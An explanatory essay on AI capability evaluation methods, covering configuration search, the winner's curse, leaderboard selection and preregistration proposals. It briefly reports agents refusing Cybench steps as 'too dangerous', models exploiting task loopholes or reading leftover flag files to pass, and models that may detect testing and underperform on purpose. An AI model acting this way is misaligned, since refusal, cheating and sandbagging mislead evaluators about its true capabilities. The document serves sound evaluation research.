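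An error message, such as one about a missing program, doesn't by itself show that the task was impossible, because a capable agent may install the program or find another way. The evaluator also has to check whether the model had any way to reach the answer, which she can often do by running a known solution in the same environment.

Faulty tasks are common even in carefully maintained test suites. When METR (2026) revised its collection of 170 tasks, it removed 15 and changed the definitions of 40 others, together about a third of the total. The usual reasons were confusing descriptions, scoring errors, and loopholes that let models pass. Loopholes raise scores, so evaluators need to read successful runs as well as failed ones. Dubois and colleagues recommend looking at successes that took suspiciously few steps, and at models that solve hard tasks but fail easy ones.

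In their own work, they ran agents on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, ten times each, and the results were unexpectedly poor. They read some of the transcripts and found that some agents had declined to take important steps, sometimes calling them "too dangerous", and others had stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" missed many refusals because the models phrased them in different ways. The researchers then had a language model read each transcript in full and sort it into one of four categories, from no refusal to a persistent one. Refusals had probably lowered the score, so it was a poorer measure of the agents' skill than it seemed.

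They investigated because the score was lower than they expected. If they had expected a poor result, they might have accepted it. METR's rule of reading every imperfect run avoids this bias, but it becomes laborious with 400 runs that may each contain millions of tokens. Automated readers make it feasible, but they also make mistakes. Dubois and colleagues recommend checking their verdicts against human judgements, ideally from people who know neither the automated verdict nor the result the researcher expects.

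### Ten days with o1

Eliciting a model's capabilities takes time with the model. METR designed its 2024 protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and around a month. That same year, it had only about ten days to test OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. The models did no better on METR's tasks than the best public model it had already evaluated, but METR said it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities".

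METR had good reason for caution. A little work on the scaffold had improved the models' performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable when access ended. The models also reasoned and planned better than their scores suggested. The evaluation therefore established a lower bound on the models' capabilities, but gave little evidence that they couldn't do more. This uncertainty came from repairs that METR had no time to try, so more careful statistics would not have reduced it.

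### What evaluators can decide in advance

Evaluators can plan much of the elicitation before they see the model. They can choose the tasks and divide them into sets, specify a starting configuration, and set the token budgets and number of attempts. They can state whether one success in ten attempts counts as a pass. They can also define the kinds of failure, name the person who will review the sorting, and decide what each log entry must contain. Under the Network's guidance, they also approve the experiments and draft reports at this stage.

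When evaluators can't set a number in advance, they can often set a rule. If a developer needs to show that a model falls below a danger threshold, METR suggests repeating the whole set of tasks until the 95% confidence interval lies below the threshold, with a correction for checking more than once. Otherwise, the developer should treat the model as above the threshold. Evaluators can also decide to stop tuning after a certain number of days or after several changes in a row bring no improvement, although the o1 case shows that they may reach a deadline well before the improvements end.

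Evaluators can't know in advance which failures will appear, which prompt or scaffold will overcome them, or how long the work will take. They can define a spurious failure beforehand, but someone still has to read the transcript and decide whether a new failure fits the definition. They also can't list every correct answer that a scoring program might reject, but they can plan to check a sample of the rejected answers by hand.

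## Which capability claims are weakened by searching for the best setup

Suppose an evaluator spends three weeks trying 20 configurations of a model on 100 hacking tasks. Her report could then contain any of these claims:

- The model has broken into a particular test server.
- It solves 39% of tasks of this kind.
- It scores above 35%, the level at which its developer has promised to add safeguards.
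- It is better at hacking than a rival company's model.
- It cannot break into a better-defended server.

All five claims are exploratory, because she chose her configurations in response to what the model did, but the search affects them differently. A search makes a test less severe, and so weakens the claim, if it makes the supporting evidence easier to obtain when the claim is false. Trying 20 configurations makes a high score by luck more likely, but it doesn't help a model break into a server that is beyond its ability. If the model does have an ability, a long search is less likely than a short one to produce only failures.

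### One verified success

If the evaluator tried 200 prompts and only the 163rd got the model to break into the server, the model still broke in, even if no plan included that prompt. The 199 failures matter for other claims, but they don't change this result.

The evaluator still has to be sure that the success was real. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) quantifies the evidence from a reproduced success. If a procedure has probability ε of producing an apparent success with a model that lacks the ability, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model has it by 1/ε. If ε is 1 in 1,000, odds of 1 to 10 become 100 to 1.

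A search can do harm here by raising ε. Suppose the scoring program wrongly passes 1 failed attempt in 1,000. Over 200 attempts, a model with no ability at all will get at least one false pass with probability

1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 0.18.

An unexamined pass then multiplies the odds by only about 5. The evaluator can solve this by reading the transcript, repeating the run on a clean copy of the server and asking a colleague to check how the model got in. Once she knows how it got in, the number of earlier attempts no longer matters.

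In mathematics, a result can be checked almost completely. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) uses 68 unsolved problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Models must prove or disprove them in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. If the formal statement matches the original problem, a proof that passes is equally valid whether it came from the first registered attempt or the 200th unplanned one.

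A success can still fail to support the claim for reasons unrelated to planning. The model may have cheated, perhaps by reading the flag from a file the testers left behind. The scoring program may have accepted a wrong answer. The answer may have been in the model's training data. Or the tester may have supplied part of it, since a prompt she refined over 20 failed attempts on one server may contain half the attack.

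In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had instead found papers that Thomas Bloom, who maintains the database of these problems, didn't know about. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it. Registering the attempt in advance would not have made the claim true, because the model had shown a useful ability to search the literature but not an ability to solve unsolved problems.

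For the 68 problems, the research organisation Epoch AI compares the dates of any solutions with the models' knowledge cutoffs, the dates at which their training data end. At the end of October 2026, the latest published cutoff of any model it had evaluated was June 2026, which is earlier than any solution to the problems. A model that can search the web could still find a later solution, so the transcripts matter too.

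To rule out hints, the evaluator can start a new session with a prompt that contains nothing specific to the task. If the model then fails, she can still claim that it succeeded with an expert's help. That earlier success may be worrying enough, because some attackers are experts.

### How often the model succeeds

A model that succeeds at a task once in 100 attempts will probably succeed at least once in 200:

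1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87.

The evaluator can truthfully report that the model has broken into the server, even though it fails 99 times out of 100. A reader may conclude that it succeeds whenever someone asks, and can't tell occasional success from reliable success unless the evaluator reports the number of attempts. For example, one success in 200 attempts gives an estimated success rate of 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01% to 2.8%. That rules out reliability, although a security team may still worry about an attacker who can try 200 times.

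If a researcher makes ten attempts with each of 20 configurations and only one attempt succeeds, the overall success rate is an average that includes configurations nobody would use again. The configuration that worked succeeded once in ten attempts, but she singled it out because it succeeded, so 10% is probably too high. She can estimate its success rate by running it another 100 times and excluding the original ten attempts.

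Two runs of the same model can differ noticeably. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 very hard mathematics problems. It solved six in each run but eight in total, because four of the eight were solved in only one run. Reporting "eight problems solved" without mentioning the second run would raise the score from 13% to 17%. The gap widens with more runs and more models. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on a larger set of problems. The share it had solved at least once seemed to level off below 50%, while pooling every run of every available model gave 57%. These were earlier models, but the number of attempts still matters when interpreting a score.

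The 68 Erdős problems show how to separate claims that a problem has been solved from claims about how often a model succeeds. In the official runs, each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Under these limits, GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, solved two problems (3%). By the end of October 2026, 17 of the problems had been solved, including any that people had solved without AI. Epoch AI lists all 17 but marks those that models solved in official runs. A valid proof settles a problem wherever it comes from, but only the official runs give a success rate, because readers know the number of attempts only for those runs.

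Earlier in 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten open mathematics problems. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thought this a fantastic result for $2,000 but added that the price should include any failed attempts. A success rate must also include failed attempts, so nobody can calculate it from a list of successes.

### The best of 20 scores

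Now suppose that the evaluator wants to report a score, and that her changes have made no difference. Each of her 20 configurations has a true success rate of 30%, and she tests each on 100 tasks. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically falls from the true rate, is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 0.046,

or 4.6 points. A single configuration will usually score between 25% and 35%. But the best of 20 independent scores lies, on average, about 1.87 standard errors above the true rate:

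30 + 1.87 × 4.6 ≈ 38.6.

She will report something near 39%, although nothing has improved. Statisticians call this effect the *winner's curse*. A reader can allow for it only if they know that she tried 20 configurations.

The tasks have become unreliable even though nobody has trained the model on them. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that the bias comes from using the same data to choose a prompt and to measure how good it is.

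The 39% figure is a high estimate because it is calculated as if the 20 scores were independent. An evaluator would normally run every configuration on the same 100 tasks, and the same model tends to solve the same ones. If she happens to pick easy tasks, all 20 scores rise together, and choosing the highest does not add to that shared increase.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured this kind of overlap in 66 image-recognition models. On average, two models agreed (both right or both wrong) on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Mania and colleagues offered this as one reason why researchers had reused the same test images for years with little sign of inflated scores. In the hacking example, independent configurations would agree on 58% of the tasks. If they agreed on 90%, their scores would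 correlate at about 0.76. The part of the luck that differs between configurations would shrink to √(1 − 0.76) ≈ 0.49 of its size, and the expected best score would be about 34% instead of 39%.

Some configurations may also really be better than others. Suppose their true rates vary around 30% with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, the same size as the noise, and that the scores are again independent. On average, the best of the 20 will score about 42% and have a true rate of about 36%. Half the apparent gain is real, but the evaluator can't tell this from the 42% score alone.

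She can find out by running the chosen configuration on held-out tasks. On average it will score about 36% if the real differences are that large and 30% if there are none. With 100 tasks, the margin of error is about 9 points, so she would need several hundred tasks to be confident of the difference. Luck is as likely to lower the held-out score as to raise it, though the score is no more precise than the original one.

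How much this matters depends on the search. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used two automatic tuning programs to search for better prompts for 11 models, using mathematics and law questions. They then scored the shortlisted prompts on a separate pool of questions and took the best score. On average, this score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference figure, depending on the subject and the tuning program.

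Not all of that was luck, because a prompt that is truly better than the others will also exceed their reference, which gives nearly equal weight to every prompt on the shortlist. They also tried choosing the best prompt on half the questions and scoring it on the other half, over ten different splits. The best score on the full pool was only 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than the score from this method, and that gap is a better guide to the part due to luck. But the gains from tuning were small too. For law questions and one of the tuning programs, switching to split halves changed whether tuning appeared to beat the default prompt in at least 12 of 44 comparisons.

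### Thresholds and rankings

An inflated score does more damage when a decision depends on which side of a line it falls. Suppose the developer has promised to add safeguards if the model scores at least 35% on the 100 tasks, and its true rate is 30%. With one configuration chosen in advance, the chance of crossing the line by luck is about 16%. With 20 independent configurations, the chance that at least one crosses it is

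1 − 0.84^20 ≈ 0.97.

The lowest of the 20 scores will average about 21%, so a developer that would rather avoid the safeguards can make a model look safer than it is by reporting a low score and leaving out the others. Readers therefore need to know how the evaluator chose the configuration and which result the evaluator or their employer would have preferred.

Searching for the best setup is legitimate, because a threshold for dangerous capability concerns what a determined user could get out of the model. Only the final measurement needs to be kept separate from the search. Evaluators can fix the threshold and the decision rule in advance, search as widely as they like on the tuning set, and then measure the chosen configuration once on the held-out set. The Frontier Model Forum adds that developers may specify in advance how large a rise in performance will trigger a fuller assessment,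 even if the model still seems far from the threshold.

Searching for the best setup can easily distort comparisons between models because the gaps are often small. If two models both have a true success rate of 30%, and the evaluator reports the best of 20 configurations for one but tries only one configuration of the other, the first will lead by up to 9 points on average. The Frontier Model Forum recommends applying prompting techniques consistently to the models under comparison. But identical prompts are not always fair, because a prompt refined for one model may suit another badly. A fairer method is to give each model the same search budget and then compare the winning configurations on the same held-out tasks.

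This selection happens on public leaderboards even if nobody intends it, because the top place tends to go to a model that is both good and lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much luck inflates the top score on 14 leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, two of the 173 entries tied for first with 79.2%, of which about 0.9 points were probably luck. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Across the 14 leaderboards, the estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and was largest on a test with only 50 tasks. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

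To test their correction, Xu and colleagues used half the tasks in each ranking to pick a winner and the other half to score it again. The winner's first score was too high by 2.4 points on average, and the correction reduced the error to 0.7 points. But the correction uses the results of every entry on the leaderboard, so it can't account for entries that a company tried and withheld.

Such withholding has happened on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by asking people to vote between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test several variants of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. To see what a company could gain from this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other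 models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference was well within chance, but a company that could withdraw the lower rating would have passed those four models without improving its own.

Many of these researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard. That is a reason for someone else to repeat their work, and the experiment with identical copies would be easy to repeat. They recommend that Chatbot Arena publish the score of every submitted variant, without letting companies withdraw any, and limit how many variants a company can test at once. If every score were public, readers could see how many variants a company had tested and correct for that.

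### Claims that a model cannot do something

To claim that a model lacks an ability, an evaluator has to see it fail, but a model that has the ability can easily fail because of a bad prompt, a broken tool or a lack of effort. How strongly the failures support the claim therefore depends on how likely the evaluator was to see a success if the model had the ability.

Searching for better configurations adds weight to a claim that a model lacks an ability, whether or not anyone planned the search, because it is an attempt to find a method more likely to reveal the ability. If a model has an ability but each attempt has only a 1% chance of revealing it, 200 attempts will all fail with probability 0.99^200, or about 13%. The evaluator needs 299 failures, a figure Kaur also gives, to bring this below 5%. If a better method would reveal the ability in 90% of attempts, a single attempt has only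 a 10% chance of failing. With the weaker method, it takes about 229 attempts for the chance that all of them fail to drop to 10%.

Repeating the same attempt is no substitute for trying different setups. In the chemistry test, the scoring program would have missed the answers below the brackets every time, even if the evaluator had run her original prompt 10,000 times. The calculation assumes that the attempts are roughly independent, so it fails if one fault affects them all, or if the model detects that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms.

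A strict plan gives the least support to claims that a model can't do something. An evaluator who registers one prompt, runs it as written and reports that the model failed has a confirmatory result, but it is very weak evidence about what the model can do. Another evaluator who fixed every fault she found, tried 20 configurations and saw no improvement from the last eight has much better evidence, though all of it is exploratory. She has to document the search, since readers can't otherwise distinguish her three weeks of work from a single careless attempt. She could strengthen the claim by running the same search on a model known to have the ability. If the search failed to find the ability in that model too, her method would be at fault.

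Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want regulators to make developers state their assumptions about elicitation and defend them before outside experts. Without a good defence, they argue, nobody should draw conclusions about a model beyond its results on the specific tests used. They think such a defence may be possible when the danger is people misusing the model. Evaluators can give themselves advantages that ordinary users lack, such as fine-tuning or a version of the model without safety training, and if they still fail, less well-equipped users probably will too. But if the danger is that a model might act harmfully on its own, evaluators have to get close to the true limit of its abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart could not see how anyone would justify a claim to have done that.

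The Frontier Model Forum suggests that evaluators put as much effort into finding the best setup as realistic attackers would. It also advises leaving a margin for better techniques or treating the result as valid only for a limited time, because users often find new ways to get more out of a model in the months after its release. An evaluator can therefore defend a narrower claim than "the model cannot do X", such as that a team of four specialists, with fine-tuning and two weeks of access, did not get the model to do X by a certain date.

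### When a discount is right

These distinctions may be too fine for the people who act on evaluation reports. A busy minister or executive may treat every exploratory result as provisional, and delay safeguards against a break-in that has already happened until a registered test repeats it. Or they may treat every such result as proof, and act on a score of 39% when the true rate is 30%. A single rule, such as giving all exploratory results half weight, would be crude, but busy people could apply it and developers would find it hard to exploit. Separate rules for separate claims give a company with a stake in the result more room to argue. It could present a lucky score as something its model "has done", or dismiss an embarrassing success as a one-off that isn't evidence of the usual rate.

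The objection has some force, and careful wording will not stop a determined company from arguing. But a single discount would do harm even if everyone applied it honestly. It would give a verified break-in less weight than it deserves. It would also give evaluators who want to clear a model a reason to stop as soon as the model fails the registered test. A colleague who spent three weeks looking for a setup that showed the capability, and found none, would have better evidence for the same conclusion, but the discount would make that evidence count for less.

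Readers can judge a claim without much statistics by asking whether the search could easily have produced the result if the claim were false. Evaluators can help by including the relevant figures in the sentence that makes the claim, for example "the model succeeded in 1 of 200 attempts" or "it scored 39% on the tuning tasks and 31% on held-out tasks". Treating a result as provisional need not cause delay, because checking a single success often takes only a few days and the developer can keep its safeguards in place until the check is complete.

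| Claim | Effect of an undisclosed search | What restores the claim's weight |
|---|---|---|
| The model has done X | None if the success is genuine, though more attempts mean more chances for a scoring error | Reading the transcript, repeating the run from a clean start, and ruling out cheating, prior exposure to the answer and hints |
| It does X at rate r | Hides failures and inflates the rate | The number of attempts, and fresh attempts or held-out tasks for the chosen configuration |
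| Its score passes a threshold | Makes a false crossing likely, or a false all-clear if someone reports a low score | A threshold and decision rule fixed in advance, and one final measurement on held-out tasks |
| It beats another model | Favours the model that got more attempts or more variants | Equal search budgets, disclosure of every variant, and the same held-out tasks for both |
| It cannot do X | Leaves readers unable to tell a thorough search from none | A documented search with varied configurations, a stated budget, defended assumptions and an expiry date |

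## Proposals for preregistering AI evaluations

An evaluator who wants to show readers how widely she searched, or who has to set a threshold before measuring, needs an agreed way to record this. Researchers have recently proposed several. One is a protocol for evaluations of any AI system. Two others come from work in which language models stand in for experimental participants or research assistants, so they need some adapting for capability tests.

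### A plan for the whole evaluation

The broadest scheme is the six-phase protocol in *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues. They complain that when the largest developers report on a new model, they say very little about why they chose the benchmarks they present or whether they ran others. The protocol adds preregistration to the structure of CRISP-DM, a procedure that a consortium designed for data-mining projects in the late 1990s.

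| Phase | What the evaluators do |
|---|---|
| 1. Goals and objectives | State the purpose of the project, the system under test, what would count as success, and the resources and risks |
| 2. Evaluation design | Compare the available methods, choose one and justify it, and decide how to analyse the data |
| 3. Project plan | Draft a timeline and a list of outputs, ask for comments, and register the plan in a time-stamped repository |
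| 4. Data collection | Check the materials, run pilots, then collect and clean the full data |
| 5. Data analysis | Look over the data, run the planned analysis, and test its assumptions |
| 6. Conclusions and review | Draw conclusions, review what went well or badly, and register a final report that explains every deviation |

Evaluators may make the registered plan public or show it only to a review board or a trusted outside party, but they have to justify their choice. They also have to distinguish the project's goal from its technical objective. In the chemistry test, the goal might be to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards, and the objective might be to estimate what share of such questions it can answer. Carro and colleagues think many evaluators decide what to measure without being clear about why.

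They apply the same thinking to red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its faults. A red team using the protocol would try to estimate risk from how likely each fault is and how much harm it could do, instead of collecting as many faults as possible. The team would have to record its failed attacks too, because it can't estimate how likely successful attacks are from those alone.

The protocol lets evaluators return to any earlier phase. If a pilot reveals a problem, they adjust the plan and document the change. In the chemistry test, the evaluator would have noticed the problem with the square brackets on a few pilot questions, corrected the prompt, documented the correction and then run the full test.

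Phase 5 is riskier because evaluators explore the data before running what the protocol calls the planned analysis, and may adjust the analysis plan if they see unexpected patterns. Suppose an evaluator sees that the model did badly on organic chemistry, decides that those questions were poorly worded, and drops them before calculating the score. She may be right about the wording, but the score is now exploratory. She has to explain the change in her final report, though by then she may be relying on memory. Carro and colleagues suggest that teams who want to work more flexibly could track their changes with a versioning system such as GitHub. That would help, although the owner of a Git repository can rewrite its history.

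Carro and colleagues also expect public registration to discourage people from running a study before they register it, because a reviewer may ask for changes to the plan, and the finished study would then no longer match it. This risk would deter a psychologist, who would have to recruit participants again, much more than someone who can rerun a benchmark overnight.

There is little evidence yet about how the protocol works in practice. Carro and colleagues applied it to six cases. Five were existing studies, for which they filled in the entries afterwards using what the original researchers had published, and the sixth was hypothetical. According to the project's website, *PREP-Eval v1.0*, the cases range from red teaming GPT-3 to choosing between two face-recognition systems. The protocol can evidently describe very different evaluations, but only new evaluations can show whether registering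 a plan changes what evaluators do or report.

### Exact prompts and a history of pilots

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) focuses more narrowly on behavioural experiments that use language models as participants. Many researchers now run such experiments to study how models play economic games or respond to moral dilemmas. Vaccaro thinks they are unusually open to abuse because researchers can change almost everything about them and run each new version in seconds, a combination that is rare elsewhere. Psychologists also have many choices to make but must spend weeks recruiting for each new version of an experiment, while standard benchmarks are easy to repeat but have fixed questions and scoring. Capability elicitation looks similar to experiments with AI agents, since evaluators may use a standard set of tasks but change the prompt, tools and scaffold around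 it.

Vaccaro simulated a study of anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just heard, to show how much the choices matter. She varied the model, the system prompt, the question, the anchor's distance from the true answer, the way the anchor was presented and the treatment of outliers, which gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong reverse anchoring, so a researcher could have picked a version to support the conclusion that models anchor, anchor in reverse or do not anchor at all. The researcher could also have picked three models from different companies that happened to give the same result, and presented the agreement as a check on that result.

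The simulation doesn't separate luck from real differences, and a model may really anchor under one system prompt but not another. The distinction hardly matters for a claim about how language models behave in general, because one version out of 2,430 misrepresents the whole either way. But it matters a lot for a claim about what a model can do, because one version that really works is enough to show the ability.

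Under Vaccaro's template, researchers register the exact version of the model ("gpt-4-0125-preview" instead of "GPT-4"), the settings that control how random its answers are, and the limits on tokens, time and retries. They also register every prompt word for word and how they will handle refusals and unreadable answers. If a second model grades the answers, they register its version and prompt too. For a model accessed over the internet, they add the date of access, because the company may alter the model without changing its name.

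All this lets another researcher repeat the experiment. It would not have prevented the errors in the chemistry test, because the evaluator could have registered the faulty prompt and scoring program in full detail.

Two other parts of the template are more useful for elicitation. In the first, researchers disclose how many versions of the prompt they piloted, on which models, and whether the early results shaped their hypotheses. Vaccaro doesn't regard trying fifteen prompts as misconduct, but readers should know about it. The number matters most if the final score comes from the pilot tasks rather than held-out ones.

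The second is a set of rules for changing the design in stages. In Vaccaro's example, a researcher registers that she will give the model 500 more tokens of context if its pilot accuracy falls below 20%, and switch to harder questions if it exceeds 90%. An evaluator could similarly register that she will change the answer format and start again on new questions if more than a tenth of the answers are unreadable to the scoring program. Such rules only work for faults that somebody has met before, but new faults are what make elicitation slow.

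A researcher who wants to show that a result holds for several prompts or models has to list them all beforehand and report the results for all of them afterwards. She may deviate from the plan if she discloses and justifies the changes. She also confirms that she has not begun collecting data.

Vaccaro places few restrictions on exploratory work. She asks researchers to label it, keep it apart from the registered tests and treat its findings as hypotheses, which they may confirm in a separate registered study. Treating findings as hypotheses is sensible for her subject, because one transcript in which a model anchors is weak evidence that models tend to anchor. It would be too strict for capability tests, because one verified break-in already shows that the model can carry one out.

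### Whether a one-dollar experiment needs a plan

The economist John Horton and two colleagues, who helped start this kind of research, doubted that registration had much to offer it. According to Vaccaro, they argued that a registered plan makes sense for ordinary experiments, where the expense keeps people from trying many versions. But when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, they wrote in 2023, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be".

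Vaccaro draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that because expense no longer limits how many versions a researcher can try, something else must. She points to meta-analysis, in which researchers combine the results of published studies. This costs almost nothing, yet many people now endorse registering the plan because researchers have so much freedom in choosing which studies to include, which outcomes to use and how to analyse them.

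Vaccaro seems right that cheap experiments create a greater need for restraint. It is less clear that registration provides it, because a researcher can privately try a hundred prompts for a hundred dollars and then register the best one. Her answer is to ask researchers for their pilot history. She admits that dishonest people can lie about it, but argues that a public record makes lying riskier. The question probably does more to help honest researchers who would otherwise have left out their pilots without thinking than to deter dishonest ones.

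Some computer scientists would say that publishing the code is enough, since anyone can then rerun the experiment. Vaccaro replies that a rerun repeats only the version the researcher chose to publish. Readers learn nothing about the versions she dropped, and reviewers seldom have the time or money to try alternatives.

Because each run costs so little, researchers could also run every version of an experiment, which would leave little to select from. Vaccaro suggests that they could register a whole set of models, prompts and settings, together with a rule for combining the results. At Horton's price, all 2,430 versions of the anchoring experiment would cost $2,430 and take about 20 hours if run one after another.

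This wouldn't work for the more expensive capability tests. Testing 2,430 configurations would cost about $8.5 million at roughly $3,500 each, the estimate given earlier for UK AISI's hacking tasks. Evaluators have to choose which configurations to try, and they sensibly base each choice on how the last one failed.

### Committing to a model that does not exist yet

A registered plan protects a study best when the researcher could not have seen the data beforehand, which is never the case with a language model that is already on sale. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way around this problem for studies that use models to classify text.

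In a hypothetical example, a researcher wants to show that her programme makes people eat less. She has participants' food diaries from the day before and the day after it, and asks a language model which day was lower in calories. The first prompt shows no effect. She rewords it, changes the output format, adjusts the settings, and reports the version that gives the result she wanted. Another researcher who reruns that version on the same model may well get the same answer.

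Under the proposed design, a researcher may tune her procedure on current models as much as she likes. She then registers the procedure and a description of which future models will qualify. When a company releases the first qualifying model, she runs the procedure on it to get her confirmatory result.

The description of eligible models has to be precise enough for a stranger to decide whether a new model qualifies. Thomas and colleagues suggest naming the eligible model families and setting price limits or minimum benchmark scores. The plan should also cover what happens if a company launches an entirely new family. The researcher sets a limit on unusable answers, and if a model exceeds it, she discards that model and moves to the next. In their own study, Thomas and colleagues set this limit at 50% and reran each unusable answer once with the same settings before excluding it.

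Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two questions whose answers they already knew, trying 11 configurations on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In one task, the models had to pick out AI-written text among 100 peer reviews from 2020, presumably written by people. In the other, the models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from people who had not taken part in any programme. The researchers counted a configuration as a successful hack if it pushed the answer at least three points above the truth, and checked whether it did so again on the next model released.

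| Task | True answer | Counted as a hack | Hacks that failed on the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reviews written by AI | 0% | 3% or more | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| Share of pairs in which the second day is lower in calories | about 50% | 53% or more | 32 of 44 (73%) |

They followed their own advice and registered the study on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Six of the seven configurations that had succeeded on the previous model failed on Grok.

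These rates are high partly because the threshold for a hack was only 53%. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the 100 pairs of diaries would reach it about three times in ten. Thomas and colleagues say they chose it to catch small shifts, and that a conventional significance test would require 59%. In the diary task, only 2 of the 184 usable combinations of model and configuration reached 59%, so most of the hacks would not have produced a publishable result.

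Of those 184 combinations, 44 (24%) crossed the 53% line. In 12 of those 44 (27%), the configuration crossed it again on the next model. So a configuration that had worked once was hardly more likely than any other to work again, which suggests that much of the original success was luck or a quirk of one model. Testing on fresh diaries might therefore have exposed many of these hacks without a new model. In the review task, the hacks carried over to the next model somewhat more often than expected by chance (6 times in 23, compared with an overall rate of 12%), though the numbers are small.

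A researcher who preregisters a test on an unreleased model can't have already tried her prompts on it. Fresh diaries don't offer the same proof, because she could have secretly tried her prompts on data that she claims to have held back.

Thomas and colleagues also considered researchers who try to game the design. Even when a researcher registered the configuration that had worked best on the latest model, or most often on earlier ones, at least 60% of the hacks failed. When the researcher used only one company's models, at least 50% failed, though some of those samples were very small. The design didn't seem to hide real effects either. When Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries to create a true difference, a measurement with the next model detected it about as often as a second measurement with the old one. The average wait for a new model would have been about two weeks.

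Capability testers can't simply adopt this design, because they are studying a specific model. If a government asks whether that model can guide a novice through a synthesis, results from its successor don't answer the question. But an organisation that tests each new release can fix its procedure before it gets access, so nobody can tune the procedure to make the new model look good or bad.

The design works because configurations often fail to transfer from one model to another, but in a capability test that failure can also make a model look weaker than it is. A prompt that worked best on last year's model may work badly on this year's. The hacks in this study were small and partly due to luck, so they are poor evidence of how well a real improvement in elicitation would transfer.

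### What official bodies ask for

Several official and semi-official documents support preregistration. According to Carro and colleagues, RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) recommends it as a gold standard for testing general-purpose AI. They also cite a similar recommendation for chemical and biological benchmarks, and UK AISI's account of its own practice, but observe that none of these explains in much detail how to do it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), on outside assessment of the leading AI companies, lists PREP-Eval among its references, which suggests interest but not use.

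According to UK AISI, governments in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science have agreed on a more modest practice than full preregistration. Evaluators should specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test, and should refer to this in their reports. This makes it harder for testers to pretend afterwards that they were asking a different question, but they can still change the prompt, scoring and analysis without telling anyone, unless other guidance stops them.

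INESIA, the French member of the Network, suggests something closer to a registered decision rule. In a paper on working with limited resources, which UK AISI summarises, it advises evaluators to establish first which decision the work will inform, who will make it, and which results would change the next step. An evaluator could write this in three sentences, date them, and give them to someone else. Readers would then know what score she considered worrying before she saw the results, and a developer could not change that threshold later.

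The July 2026 guidance from the Network (NAAIMES) is more detailed about procedure, with instructions for dividing tasks and recording changes made during elicitation. But it leaves the interpretation of results out of its scope, so it does not help evaluators judge how much a deviation should weaken their conclusions, even if they keep every record it asks for. It also excludes red teaming. For the further problems that agent tests raise with reliability, scaffold design and the set-up of the isolated environment in which an agent runs, it refers evaluators to METR's protocol and to NIST AI 800-2, which the US standards institute issued as a draft in January 2026. The guidance is therefore least complete for agent tests and red teaming, where evaluators improvise most and plans are hardest to keep.

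### An empty field

One attempt to count preregistered AI evaluations found none, though this is weaker evidence of their absence than it seems. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a public tool that gathers published test results and shows readers what information is missing from them. By June 2026 it covered 635 benchmarks and 5,816 models. The tool has a field for a link to a preregistration, and 0.0% of the benchmarks had an entry.

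Evaluators may have registered some of these evaluations even though the field is empty, because Reuel and colleagues deliberately built the tool around published documents and left commitments made before a run to separate registries. They hope to link their records to PREP-Eval registrations once a system for these exists. For now, a reader who starts from a published score cannot use the tool to find a plan, even if the evaluators wrote one.

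The gaps in other fields are more informative, because any evaluator knows the missing facts by the time she publishes. Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. The temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, was missing from 94%, and the limit on output length from 96%. For tests of agents, the evaluation plan and the limits on each run were missing every time, so a reader could not tell whether a higher score came from a better model or a larger token budget. Some of this information may exist in places the tool doesn't search, since it relies on a volunteer-built collection of results.

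Reuel and colleagues found 180 cases in which both a developer and an independent tester had reported the same model's results on the same benchmark. In these cases, the developers reported none of the basic settings, and the independent testers reported about 17% of them. Where several organisations had published comparable scores, the scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in about half of the cases. Three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on one mathematics test that ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%, probably because they had set up the test differently.

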